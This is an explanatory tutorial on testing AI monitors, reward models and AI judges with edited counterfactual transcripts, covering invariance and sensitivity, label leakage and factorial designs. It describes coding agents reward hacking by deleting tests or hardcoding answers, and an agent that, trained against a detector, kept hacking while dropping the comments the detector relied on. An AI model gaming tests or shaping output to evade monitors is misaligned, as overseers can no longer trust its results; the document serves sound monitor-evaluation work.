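# Testing what an AI monitor responds to with synthetic controlled variation

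## What it means to test a monitor by changing one attribute

A monitor is a model or classifier, such as a purpose-built detector, reward model or AI judge, that scores the outputs or actions of another AI system. Developers use monitors to flag misconduct, choose between candidate answers and supply the reward in training. In any of these uses, a monitor can give the right score for the wrong reason. For example, a detector of dishonesty may respond to hesitant wording, and a detector of cheating may respond to the length of the code. One way to detect this is controlled variation, in which a tester takes an output, produces a second version that differs in a chosen property, and checks whether the score changes. The versions are synthetic because a person, or more often a language model, writes them for the test.

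A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs. When its code fails a test, it can get a passing grade by repairing the code or by deleting the test. Deleting the test is a case of reward hacking, which means collecting the reward for a task without doing the task. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for reward hacking that computes a cheating score from the numbers the agent's model produces internally while writing code. A monitor can also be an ordinary language model with instructions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) evaluates monitors of this kind. Its prompt assigns the model the role of safety auditor and supplies a task along with another model's reasoning and response. The model must then answer true or false on whether misbehaviour occurred.

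A reward model scores a response as a stand-in for human preference, and developers train chatbots to get higher scores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to score film reviews. Correcting the spelling in a review full of misspellings raised its score from −7.6 to −5.6.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on deciding whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, if the evidence shows that a method may improve results in one basin, a claim about all basins goes too far.

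### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually evaluate a monitor by its accuracy, which is how often its verdicts match the labels on examples they held back from training. Accuracy doesn't show which features of the text produced the verdicts, and in many datasets a monitor could predict the labels from more than one feature.

Chen and colleagues tested how often a program could guess which of two responses to the same prompt was preferred, using only their surface form (punctuation, formatting, patterns of characters). Random guessing would be right half the time. The program matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response is right on 59.7% of pairs, although the benchmark's makers had limited the length of the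 preferred responses so that favouring long answers would not raise a model's score. If a judge agrees with two-thirds of the MT-Bench votes, we cannot tell from that figure whether it weighed the answers or reacted to their layout. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the human voters themselves favoured certain lengths, in which case the surface signal is partly a real preference.

The reward-hacking detectors trained by Jiang and colleagues are a starker case. The training labels for several of them counted a piece of work as a hack only if it had fooled the visible tests. Results are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors that read internal states had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99 for successful hacks. For all attempted hacks, including those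 that failed, the same detectors had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65. A figure below 0.5 means that a detector tends to score attempts at cheating lower than honest work. The successful hacks came from only 20 problems, so the high figures are rough, but a similar gap appeared with a second agent model. The results for successful hacks alone would have wrongly suggested that these detectors recognise cheating.

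### Attributes, spurious features and shortcuts

An attribute is a property of an output that a tester can vary, such as its length, tone or correctness, or whether it contains a hack. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one output that are meant to differ in a single attribute.

Some attributes, called spurious features, predict the correct label in a dataset but play no part in determining it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose that reviewers in some dataset like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both appear mostly in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so "pizza" is the spurious feature. Reviewers elsewhere may well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein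 mainly concludes that statistics alone cannot separate the two kinds of word, because nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree. Someone who knows the task has to say which correlations are spurious.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features and fails when those features no longer predict the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together many findings under this name. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but does no better than guessing once the shapes move, because it learned the positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: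 go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three fit test pictures from the same source equally well, however many there are.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) documents a language model's use of a shortcut in text. Each item in the task gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. BERT, a leading language model of the time, reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao then found words that gave away the answer. In 64% of the items, only one assumption contains "not", and choosing that assumption is right 61% of the time. When they withheld the claim and the reason, which leaves no argument to understand, BERT still reached 71%. Finally, they added a copy of every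 item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each giveaway word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best result fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

### Confounding, and how an edit is meant to remove it

Comparing a reward model's average scores on positive and negative reviews can give a misleading measure of its response to sentiment, as Reber and colleagues explain. If the negative reviews also contain more typos, the difference in averages reflects both sentiment and typos. Suppose that typos lower a review's score by 2 points, as they did in the pair above, and that sentiment has no effect. If 60% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones contain typos, typos lower the negative average by 1.2 points and the positive average by 0.2. The positive reviews then average a full point higher, even though the model ignores sentiment.

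In symbols, let *R(X, Y)* be the score for response *Y* to prompt *X*, and let *W* be 1 when the attribute is present and 0 when it is absent. The comparison of averages estimates

$$E[R(X,Y) \mid W=1] - E[R(X,Y) \mid W=0].$$

The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect, the mean change in score when the attribute is switched on and all else is held fixed:

$$E[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))].$$

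*Y(1)* and *Y(0)* are the same response with and without the attribute. A dataset normally contains only one of them, so we create the other by editing. Because each text serves as its own comparison, its topic, length and typos cancel in the subtraction. Collecting more data from the same source does not remove these differences from a comparison of averages, because the larger sample has the same mixture of features.

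Reber and colleagues tried this with an attribute whose true effect should be close to zero, the opening letter of a film review. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening letter affected the reward model's score. Comparing average scores showed a penalty for opening with a vowel, and the penalty grew as they added more typos. Editing each review to change its opening letter should have fixed this, but the language model that made the edits also corrected the typos without being asked, so comparing the original and edited reviews gave a biased estimate too. Reber and colleagues removed the bias by having the model rewrite each review twice. An edit isolates an attribute only if the editor leaves everything else unchanged, and any unintended difference is called an off-target change.

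Confounding can also hide an effect. Eisenstein gives an example in which positive reviews are split evenly between phrases like "was great" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative reviews between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". Because "wasn't" is equally common in both groups, a comparison of averages would show no effect. But changing "was" to "wasn't" in a sentence reverses its meaning, so an edit would reveal the effect.

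### From test suites to rewriting by language models

Language processing researchers developed these tests for ordinary text classifiers, and at first people wrote the edits. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised pairs of sentences from a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. A model that saw only one sentence of each pair had reached 69% accuracy, even though the answer depends on both. After it was retrained with the revised pairs included, its accuracy fell to 44%.

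*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general test suite, CheckList, modelled on how software engineers test programs without looking inside them. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the prediction the same. A directional test makes a change that should have a known effect on the prediction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs a labelled dataset, since each compares two predictions. Google's commercial sentiment service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases when only a place name changed, and rated a message as more positive in 34.6% of cases when a negative phrase was added.

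In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset makers edit their own test items by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct answer. They did this for ten datasets, and models performed up to 25% worse on the edited items. About a week of one person's work produced about 1,000 edited items. They advised against automating the edits that change the correct answer, because a program that could make them would usually already have to be able to do the task.

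Language models later met that condition. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used one to write training data, with variants that were freer and more natural than the minimal edits of earlier work. By 2025, Reber and colleagues could instruct a general-purpose model to change only the sentiment of a text. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

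A test of this kind can support the claim that the monitor's score changes when this attribute changes in these texts, but people who deploy a monitor usually want to know whether it will catch the failures that occur in use. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from the social sciences that fit this distinction. An estimate has internal validity if it reflects a genuine causal effect, and external validity if the effect holds in the setting that matters. The paper is about experiments on how to train large models, where an effect measured on a small model can be real and still not hold for a large one.

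For a monitor, external validity depends on a link between the test texts and the texts it will process in use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that this link breaks when the mix of inputs changes or when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The future mix is hard to predict for conversational systems, because what users type depends on their own choices, the system's earlier replies and the product's design. Failures written for a test may also differ from failures that occur unprompted.

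The attribute changed in the test may be only one of the ways a failure can appear. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that when several features determine the right answer, people making minimal edits tend to follow simple patterns and change only a few of those features. This problem could arise with one of Jiang and colleagues' simpler detectors, which used 15 features of the code's parsed structure. When the agent could edit the test file, 98% of the hacks involved doing so, and the detector reached an AUROC of 0.99. When the test file was read-only, the agent had to cheat in other ways, such as writing the expected answers into the program, and the AUROC was 0.50. A counterfactual test that inserted and removed edits to the test file would very probably have found a large and genuine effect on this detector's score.

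The size of the effect also matters. If a monitor raises an alarm at 0.9 and inserting a hack lifts the score from 0.2 to 0.5, the effect is substantial but too small to trigger the alarm.

Failures can also change after the test. Jiang and colleagues used a detector based on word frequencies as a penalty while training an agent. The detector's AUROC on the agent's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by training step 240. The agent was still hacking, but its hacks contained hardly any comments, and the detector scored 339 of 344 below 0.5.

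A bad test result is better evidence of how a monitor will perform in use than a good one. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right, since nobody can write every possible edit. Even after a bad result, a monitor can still perform well in use for as long as the spurious feature it relies on is correlated with the correct answer. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It performed well until it received scans from hospitals it had not seen.

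## Stating what the monitor should react to and what it should ignore

A controlled test starts by stating which edits to a transcript should change the monitor's verdict and which should not. Suppose a monitor flags coding agents for tampering with tests, and in one transcript the agent repaired the code honestly. Renaming variables, adding comments or reformatting the code should not change the verdict. Editing the transcript so that the agent deletes a test instead of repairing the code should change it. A controlled test needs both harmless edits, which leave the correct verdict unchanged, and meaningful edits, which change it.

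Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the monitor is for. Rewriting a sentence more formally is harmless if a judge assesses whether a claim fits its evidence, but meaningful if the judge assesses tone. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) presents a tool for auditing AI judges in which a planning model proposes the edits. In one audit, the planning model did not include length changes among the harmless edits, because the judge's grading instructions rewarded depth and a longer answer could deserve a higher score.

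The size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate whether the monitor should react to it. Changing "some" to "all" can reverse the correct verdict, and rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it unchanged. Even with a written list of what the monitor should ignore, it is easy to misclassify an edit. In their study of scientific claims, Chen and colleagues planned to use added hedges as a harmless edit, but removed them because hedging weakens a claim, and the strength of claims was one of the things the judges were supposed to assess.

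Writing the expectations down helps testers find faults. In a user study of CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues' suite of invariance and directional tests, practitioners who had it wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Let *J(x)* be the monitor's verdict on a text *x*, and let *Tx* be the text after an edit *T*. Invariance, *S*, is the probability that a harmless edit leaves the verdict unchanged. Sensitivity, *R*, is the probability that a meaningful edit changes it:

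$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{for harmless } T,$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{for meaningful } T.$$

Suppose a tester makes 200 harmless edits and 200 meaningful ones. The monitor's verdict stays the same after 190 of the harmless edits, so *S* = 0.95, and changes after 64 of the meaningful edits, so *R* = 0.32. If each edit is made to a different text, the 95% intervals are about 0.92 to 0.98 for *S* and 0.26 to 0.38 for *R*. A test with only harmless edits would have made this monitor look excellent, because it would not have shown that the verdict stayed the same after 136 of the 200 meaningful edits.

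Neither number determines the other. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible, by constructing a judge that switches its verdict at random, with separate probabilities for harmless and meaningful edits.

A single summary score is therefore misleading. The average of *S* and *R* is 0.5 for both of the useless judges above. Pooling all the edits into one pass rate is even more misleading when most of them are harmless. With nine harmless edits for every meaningful one, the judge that never reacts has a pass rate of 90%, and the monitor in the worked example has a pass rate of 89%.

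A monitor can score high on both numbers and still give wrong verdicts, because *R* counts a change in either direction. A monitor that flagged every honest repair and cleared every hack would have *S* = 1 and *R* = 1. The tester also has to check the verdicts on the original texts, or count only changes in the right direction, as Hassell and colleagues do.

Training that raises invariance can lower sensitivity. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied image classifiers trained to ignore small changes to handwritten digits. They altered digits until people read a different digit, while keeping the changes within the size that the classifiers were meant to ignore. Changing 20 pixels, for example, turned a 3 into a 5. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87%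 of test images under any change up to a set size. On the altered digits, it agreed with people 60% of the time when a program had made the alterations and 12% when people had made them. A developer who trains a monitor to ignore paraphrase or tone therefore has reason to measure *R* again afterwards.

### Comparing monitors at matched invariance

Many monitors produce a graded score, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. Moving the threshold changes both *S* and *R*, so a comparison at default settings may only show where each developer put the threshold. Suppose two monitors give these results:

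| Alarm threshold | Monitor A: *S* | Monitor A: *R* | Monitor B: *S* | Monitor B: *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

If monitor A comes with a threshold of 0.5 and monitor B with 0.7, A looks more sensitive because it responds to 60% of the meaningful edits and B to 45%. But A also changes its verdict after 20% of the harmless edits. When the thresholds are adjusted so that both monitors have an invariance of 0.90, meaning they keep their verdict after 90% of the harmless edits, B responds to 55% of the meaningful edits and A to 40%.

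To make this comparison, the tester scores every original and edited text once, stores the scores and applies a range of thresholds to them. Among the thresholds that keep *S* above a floor such as 0.90, the tester reports the one with the highest *R*. The tester should set the floor before anyone sees the results. Since picking the best threshold inflates every monitor's results a little, it is safer to pick the threshold using half of the texts and report *S* and *R* on the other half.

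A prompted judge usually gives a verdict without a score. Chen and colleagues therefore ask each judge for a grade on a fixed scale and apply the thresholds themselves. But these grades can be coarse or unstable. One judge's grades allowed only two usable thresholds. Another judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeated its grade for the same text only 41% of the time, even with random sampling switched off.

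Hassell and colleagues measure this instability by running the judge several times on unedited texts. In an audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 4.0% of verdicts changed on a repeat run and 15.9% changed when the grading criteria were reordered, so most of the changes after reordering were responses to the order. A judge that is stable on repeat runs can still react to harmless edits. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, changed its preference between two search agents' answers on at most 0.4% of repeat runs but after 14% to 16% of harmless edits.

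### Seven judges and overclaiming in science

Chen and colleagues measured both numbers for seven judges across what they count as four domains. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence.

Four of the seven kinds of meaningful edit enlarged a claim's scope (the cases it covers) by widening the population, extending the claim to a neighbouring field, strengthening a quantifier, or restating a single observation as a standing fact. The other three raised its strength (how firmly it is stated) by deleting the conditions of the observation, removing a hedge, or adding an intensifier such as "substantially". The five planned harmless edits changed formatting, register or clause order, padded the sentence, or elaborated on something already in it.

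One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them for unwanted changes, and the judges came from neither family. Three people labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and any two of them agreed on about 85% of pairs. An edit stayed in the test only if the majority label matched its intended effect, which it did for 246 of 288 meaningful edits.

Chen and colleagues kept only 96 of 190 harmless edits. They had decided in advance to drop any kind of edit on which agreement fell below 0.75, and this rule removed both of the kinds that changed length. Part of the problem was that the editing model had padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch of 46 edits, annotators found that 67% changed the claim. Telling the model to avoid such phrases did not work, but using a program to search for them cut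 the figure to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing a thing more precisely changes the claim.

When every judge was held to an invariance of at least 0.90, the average invariance (*S*) was 0.945 and the average sensitivity (*R*) was 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, but still missed more than two in five meaningful changes. Llama 4 Scout would rank near the top on invariance alone, at 0.979, but it had the lowest sensitivity, 0.093.

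The judges responded to 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, an average gap of 12.1 percentage points. All seven responded more often to scope edits, with gaps ranging from 0.3 to 22.2 points. Chen and colleagues resampled the original sentences to estimate the uncertainty in the average gap, which gave an interval of 5.2 to 18.9 points. Scope edits tended to lengthen the sentence and strength edits to shorten it, but the gap remained among edits that lengthened the sentence (14.9 points) and among edits that shortened it (7.3 points).

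Scope and strength may not be the best way to divide the edits. Judges noticed deleted conditions, a strength edit, 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues tried a different grouping after seeing the data, and it explained 50% of the variation between kinds of edit, compared with 40% for scope and strength. The difference between the extremes is clearer, with judges responding most often to strengthened quantifiers (44.5%) and least often to removed hedges (21.0%).

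These figures apply only to judging whether a scientific claim overreaches, and a detector of lies or reward hacking could have quite different ones. The invariance figure is probably too high, because it covers only three kinds of harmless edit and omits length, one of the best-known influences on judges. The judges were also small or inexpensive models, mostly from 2025. The paper's abstract reports that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but its results section lists that experiment as not yet run.

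### When a model decides what the right verdict is

*R* is informative only if the meaningful edits change the correct verdict. Testers often have a language model confirm this, because human labels are slow and expensive. The test can then become circular, because edits whose effect the labelling model misses are dropped, and a judge that misses the same effects gets a high *R* on the rest.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem. An early version of their pipeline kept an edit only if the checking model classified it as making the claim go further. The model rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks, each time on the grounds that the wording had changed but the difference didn't matter. They later recorded the model's classifications without using them to filter edits. It classified 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits as going further, so filtering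 on this basis would have kept only about 70 of the strength edits. Human labellers confirmed 130 of the 144 edits in their sample.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes the same risk in tests of grammar, where a model passes an item by assigning a higher probability to an acceptable sentence than to a faulty one. If the validating model ranks the sentences the same way as the tested model, validation removes the items that the tested model would have failed. The paper checks this against individual human judgments on 348 English and 1,693 Quebec French pairs and concludes that LLM validation makes the benchmarks easier for language models.

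Models judge edits better when the intended change is plain. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two model judges checked 529 edits meant to change what a review said about food or service. According to human labels, the judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, which raised the share of correct edits among those kept from 83% to 94%. They also rejected half of the correct edits, partly because of fluency and other changes that the human labels did not cover. If the rejected edits are the subtler ones, the remaining test is too easy, so people should label a sample of both rejected and accepted edits.

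For some monitors, the tester doesn't have to rely on anyone's opinion. A program can confirm that an agent's test file is missing, or that code now fails a hidden test it used to pass.

### Sensitivity in other tasks

Earlier studies had measured sensitivity in judges, though Chen and colleagues say they knew of none. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) deliberately put errors of fact, reasoning, coherence or instruction following into 2,400 answers. Five widely used evaluator models missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. Chen and colleagues' contribution is to measure *S* and *R* together, with people deciding which edits are meaningful.

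More recent judges show a similar gap on school mathematics. Hassell and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna decide whether an answer and its working were correct. Its accuracy was at least 96%, and 0.7% of harmless edits changed its verdict. But it detected only 41% of deliberate degradations when Qwen 3.8 Max wrote them and 55% when Kimi K3 did. Across all the judges and tasks, switching the editing model changed the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average and the response to harmless edits by 0.5. Measured sensitivity therefore depends on which model writes the edits. A model also validated these edits, so some of the missed degradations may not have made the answer wrong.

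In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) come closer to monitoring agents. They edited transcripts of agents given harmful tasks so that some broke the grading rules and others satisfied them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 15 of the 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rules, but on only 11 of the 16 with inserted violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the violations, with 14 right, than on the transcripts edited to satisfy the rules, with 12. Sixteen transcripts of each kind are too few to rank the judges. People also had to correct 14 of the 16 inserted violations by hand, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered.

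A tester can also change the criterion and keep the response the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations and reversed the meaning of the grading rule, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in 16.8% of pairs with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rules and people checked them only qualitatively, so some reversals may have been faulty. Even so, the low rates suggest that many verdicts barely depended on the rule.

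### Label leakage

Even a test set with correct labels can be too easy if surface features predict the labels. This is called label leakage, and it can hide a lack of sensitivity. Chen and colleagues used three simple predictors to look for it in RewardBench, MT-Bench and other test sets. One received only the length of a response, another also received counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedges, and the third received short runs of characters.

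The reported result is that surface form recovered 55% to 67% of labels across five public sets, but that range covers only four of them. It leaves out HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of single responses rather than pairs. Surface form predicted those ratings poorly, with agreement of 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the paired sets, surface form recovered the smallest share of labels in RM-Bench, at 54.7%. RM-Bench includes each answer at three levels of style, so that style varies independently of correctness.

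Chen and colleagues' main example of a control that backfired is RewardBench, whose bias towards short answers they attribute to its makers' limit on the length of preferred responses. The bias is real, but the explanation is doubtful, because *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes no such limit for the whole set. Lambert and colleagues matched average length in one subset of 95 pairs, by choosing two models that wrote answers of similar length.

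The overall bias also hides opposite biases in different categories. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) reports that the longer answer is preferred in 79.1% of RewardBench's Chat pairs but only 6.5% of its Math pairs. Weighted by category size, its figures imply that choosing the longer answer in Chat and the shorter one everywhere else would be right on about 70% of the set, counting ties as correct. A check for leakage should therefore test each category separately.

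### Checking one's own test set

The tester first lists features that cannot determine the right answer, such as length, punctuation, negations and hedges, and fits a simple classifier to them. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used six such features on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. Without seeing the questions, the classifier told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Removing the count of negations lowered this to 62.5%. Some of the signal from negations is legitimate, since the truthful reply to a misconception is often "no".

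The classifier should receive its input in the same form as the monitor, either one response at a time or two side by side, because a set can leak the label in one form and not in the other. Its accuracy must be measured on texts it was not trained on. Both members of a pair, and preferably everything from the same source document, must stay on the same side of the split, or the classifier can recover the label by recognising the document. The tester then repeats the whole procedure many times with freshly shuffled labels to see how high the accuracy can go by chance.

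The same check works on a set of edits. If the classifier can tell meaningful edits from harmless ones by their length, a high *R* may only mean that the monitor responds to length.

When surface features predict the labels in a set, the tester can rewrite the items, balance them or remove the worst. Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the surface pattern, until 476 of the 790 pairs remained and the surface-feature classifier's AUROC had fallen from 0.715 to 0.528. They then trained truth classifiers on the full and reduced sets and tested them on new pairs in which the false answer had the surface features of a true one. A truth classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was right on 26.7% of these pairs after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the reduced one. The two versions did about equally well on pairs written without regard to surface features.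 A low AUROC rules out only the listed features, and the surface-feature classifier could not detect patterns that involve question and answer together because it never saw the questions.

Lie detectors need a further control, because the people or models that lie in a dataset often differ from the honest ones in other ways. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) studied language models playing Werewolf, a game in which some roles require deception. Surface classifiers based on word counts could tell roles apart, but they did as well or better at separating ordinary villagers from players on the same side with special powers, two groups that did not differ in deception. The classifiers had learned each role's vocabulary. Anyone testing a lie detector can run a surface classifier on two groups that are similarly matched in deception. If it does equally well there, its success on the lies is no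 evidence that the dataset isolates lying.

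## Choosing which combinations of attributes to test

A monitor's response to one attribute can depend on what else is in the text. For example, a deleted test might raise a reward-hacking detector's score sharply in a plainly worded transcript, but much less in one full of words like "bypass" and "exploit", because those words have already raised the score. A tester who only edits plainly worded transcripts would miss this difference. The tester therefore has to choose which other attributes to vary and which combinations to include.

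### Testing every combination

The standard method is a factorial design, in which the experimenter varies several attributes and tests every combination of their settings. The method comes from farm trials, where the usual advice was to ask nature one question at a time. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, called this advice "wholly mistaken". For instance, a trial that compares fertilisers on a single variety of wheat cannot show whether the best fertiliser depends on the variety. With *k* attributes that have two settings each, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations, so three attributes need 8 and ten need 1,024.

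Suppose a tester writes four versions of each of a set of coding transcripts, with and without a hack, and with plain or alarming wording. A detector gives them these mean scores out of 100:

| | Plain wording | Alarming words | Effect of alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hack | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Hack | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Effect of hack | +70 | +45 | |

The main effect of an attribute is its effect averaged over the settings of the others. For the hack this is (70 + 45)/2 = 57.5, and for the wording it is (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5. The interaction is the amount by which one attribute's effect depends on the setting of the other. If $m_{hw}$ is the mean score with hack setting *h* and wording setting *w* (1 for present, 0 for absent), the interaction is

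$$(m_{11} - m_{01}) - (m_{10} - m_{00}) = 45 - 70 = -25.$$

Alarming words and the hack each reduce the other's effect by 25 points. Some textbooks and software halve this figure and would report −12.5.

A tester who changed one attribute at a time from a plain, honest transcript would find an effect of 70 for the hack and 30 for the alarming words. Adding both to the baseline of 10 predicts a score of 110 for a hack with alarming words, which is above the maximum. The real score is 85. A second tester who started from honest transcripts with alarming words would find a hack effect of only 45. The two testers would report different hack effects for the same detector, and neither could tell why.

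Part of this interaction could come from the limit of the scale, since a score of 80 has little room to rise. The tester can check by treating the scores as percentages and converting them to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. The hack effect is then 3.58 with plain wording and 2.14 with alarming words, so an interaction remains. Other interactions appear on one scale but not another, so the tester should say which scale the figures use.

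Factorial designs also make better use of the data, because every score contributes to every main effect. With three attributes and one score for each of the eight combinations, each main effect is the difference between the average of four scores and the average of the other four. Changing one attribute at a time would take 16 scores for the same precision, four at the baseline and four for each change. This comparison assumes no interactions, because the two methods estimate different quantities when attributes interact.

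Another advantage is that the results apply more widely. Walker (1938) argued in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments* that a conclusion has a wider basis if other conditions varied during the experiment than if they stayed constant, however many times the experimenter repeated the trial. A hack effect that holds across wordings, lengths and programming languages is better evidence about a detector than the same effect measured very precisely in one kind of transcript.

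An interaction is harder to estimate than a main effect. With the same number of scores in each combination, its standard error is twice as large, because it combines four averages that each use a quarter of the data. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many scores, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many. A test that finds no significant interaction may have had too few scores to detect one.

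Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, credits Fisher with developing the notion of interaction. She says his explanation leads directly to the principle of marginality, under which an analysis that includes an interaction must also include the main effects of the attributes involved. A tester therefore needs to give readers the 70 and the 45 as well as the 57.5.

### How the result depends on the mix of texts

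The figure of 57.5 gives plain and alarming wording equal weight, because the tester wrote equal numbers of each. Suppose that 90% of natural cases contain alarming words. The average hack effect in those cases is

$$0.1 \times 70 + 0.9 \times 45 = 47.5.$$

If a share *p* of the texts contain alarming words, the hack effect is 70 − 25*p*. Changing the mix changes the effect by the interaction times the change in *p*, so raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 changes it by −25 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −10. Without an interaction, changing the mix would not change the effect.

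The tester also has to decide which natural cases to use. Suppose that alarming words appear in 20% of honest transcripts and 90% of transcripts with hacks. Adding hacks to the honest transcripts would raise their average score by 65 points, which is how much the detector's score would rise if agents that now work honestly began to hack and kept their wording. Removing the hacks from the transcripts that have them would lower their average score by 47.5 points, which is how much of the score of existing hacks comes from the hack itself. Comparing the average scores of the two groups gives 84.5 − 16 = 68.5, which is larger than both because it includes some of the effect of the wording.

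### Testing only some of the combinations

When there are too many combinations to test, a tester can use a fractional design, which leaves some out according to a rule. Suppose the tester wants to add length as a third attribute but can test only four of the eight combinations. The hack is *A*, alarming words are *B* and length is *C*, each coded as +1 when the text has the hack, has alarming words or is long, and −1 otherwise. A common choice, called a half-fraction, sets *C* = *AB*. A text is then long if it has both the hack and alarming words or neither, and short if it has only one.

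Suppose also that length has no effect on the detector, so the scores are the same as before:

| Hack (*A*) | Alarming words (*B*) | Length (*C* = *AB*) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 (long) | 10 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 (short) | 80 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 (short) | 40 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 (long) | 85 |

The long texts average 47.5 and the short ones 60. The tester would conclude that length lowers the score by 12.5 points, although length has no effect. The 12.5-point drop is half of the −25 interaction between the hack and the wording. This design uses the same comparison to estimate the effect of length and that interaction, so no analysis of these four scores can separate them. Statisticians call the two effects aliases. Likewise, the hack effect is aliased with the interaction between wording and length, and the wording effect with the interaction between hack and length.

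Testing the other four combinations, where *C* = −*AB*, would give an estimate that length raises the score by 12.5 points. Averaging this with the estimate from the first four would give the correct effect, which is zero.

Fractions of larger designs lose less information. With four attributes, setting *D* = *ABC* gives eight combinations instead of 16. No main effect then has a two-way interaction as its alias, but the two-way interactions are still aliases of each other in pairs, such as *AB* and *CD*. With five attributes, setting *E* = *ABCD* gives 16 combinations instead of 32, and the tester can estimate every main effect and every two-way interaction if interactions among three or more attributes are negligible. The smallest fractions are risky for testing monitors because monitor scores often have an upper limit, which can itself create interactions. Scoring more texts usually takes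 little work, so using a fraction mainly saves the work of writing the versions and checking them for off-target changes.

### Comparing versions of the same base text

In a field trial, a block is a group of neighbouring plots with similar soil, and the experimenter compares treatments within each block. In a test of a monitor, each base text (the original that the tester edits) can serve as a block. The tester makes every version of each base text, so every comparison is between versions of the same text, as in a counterfactual pair.

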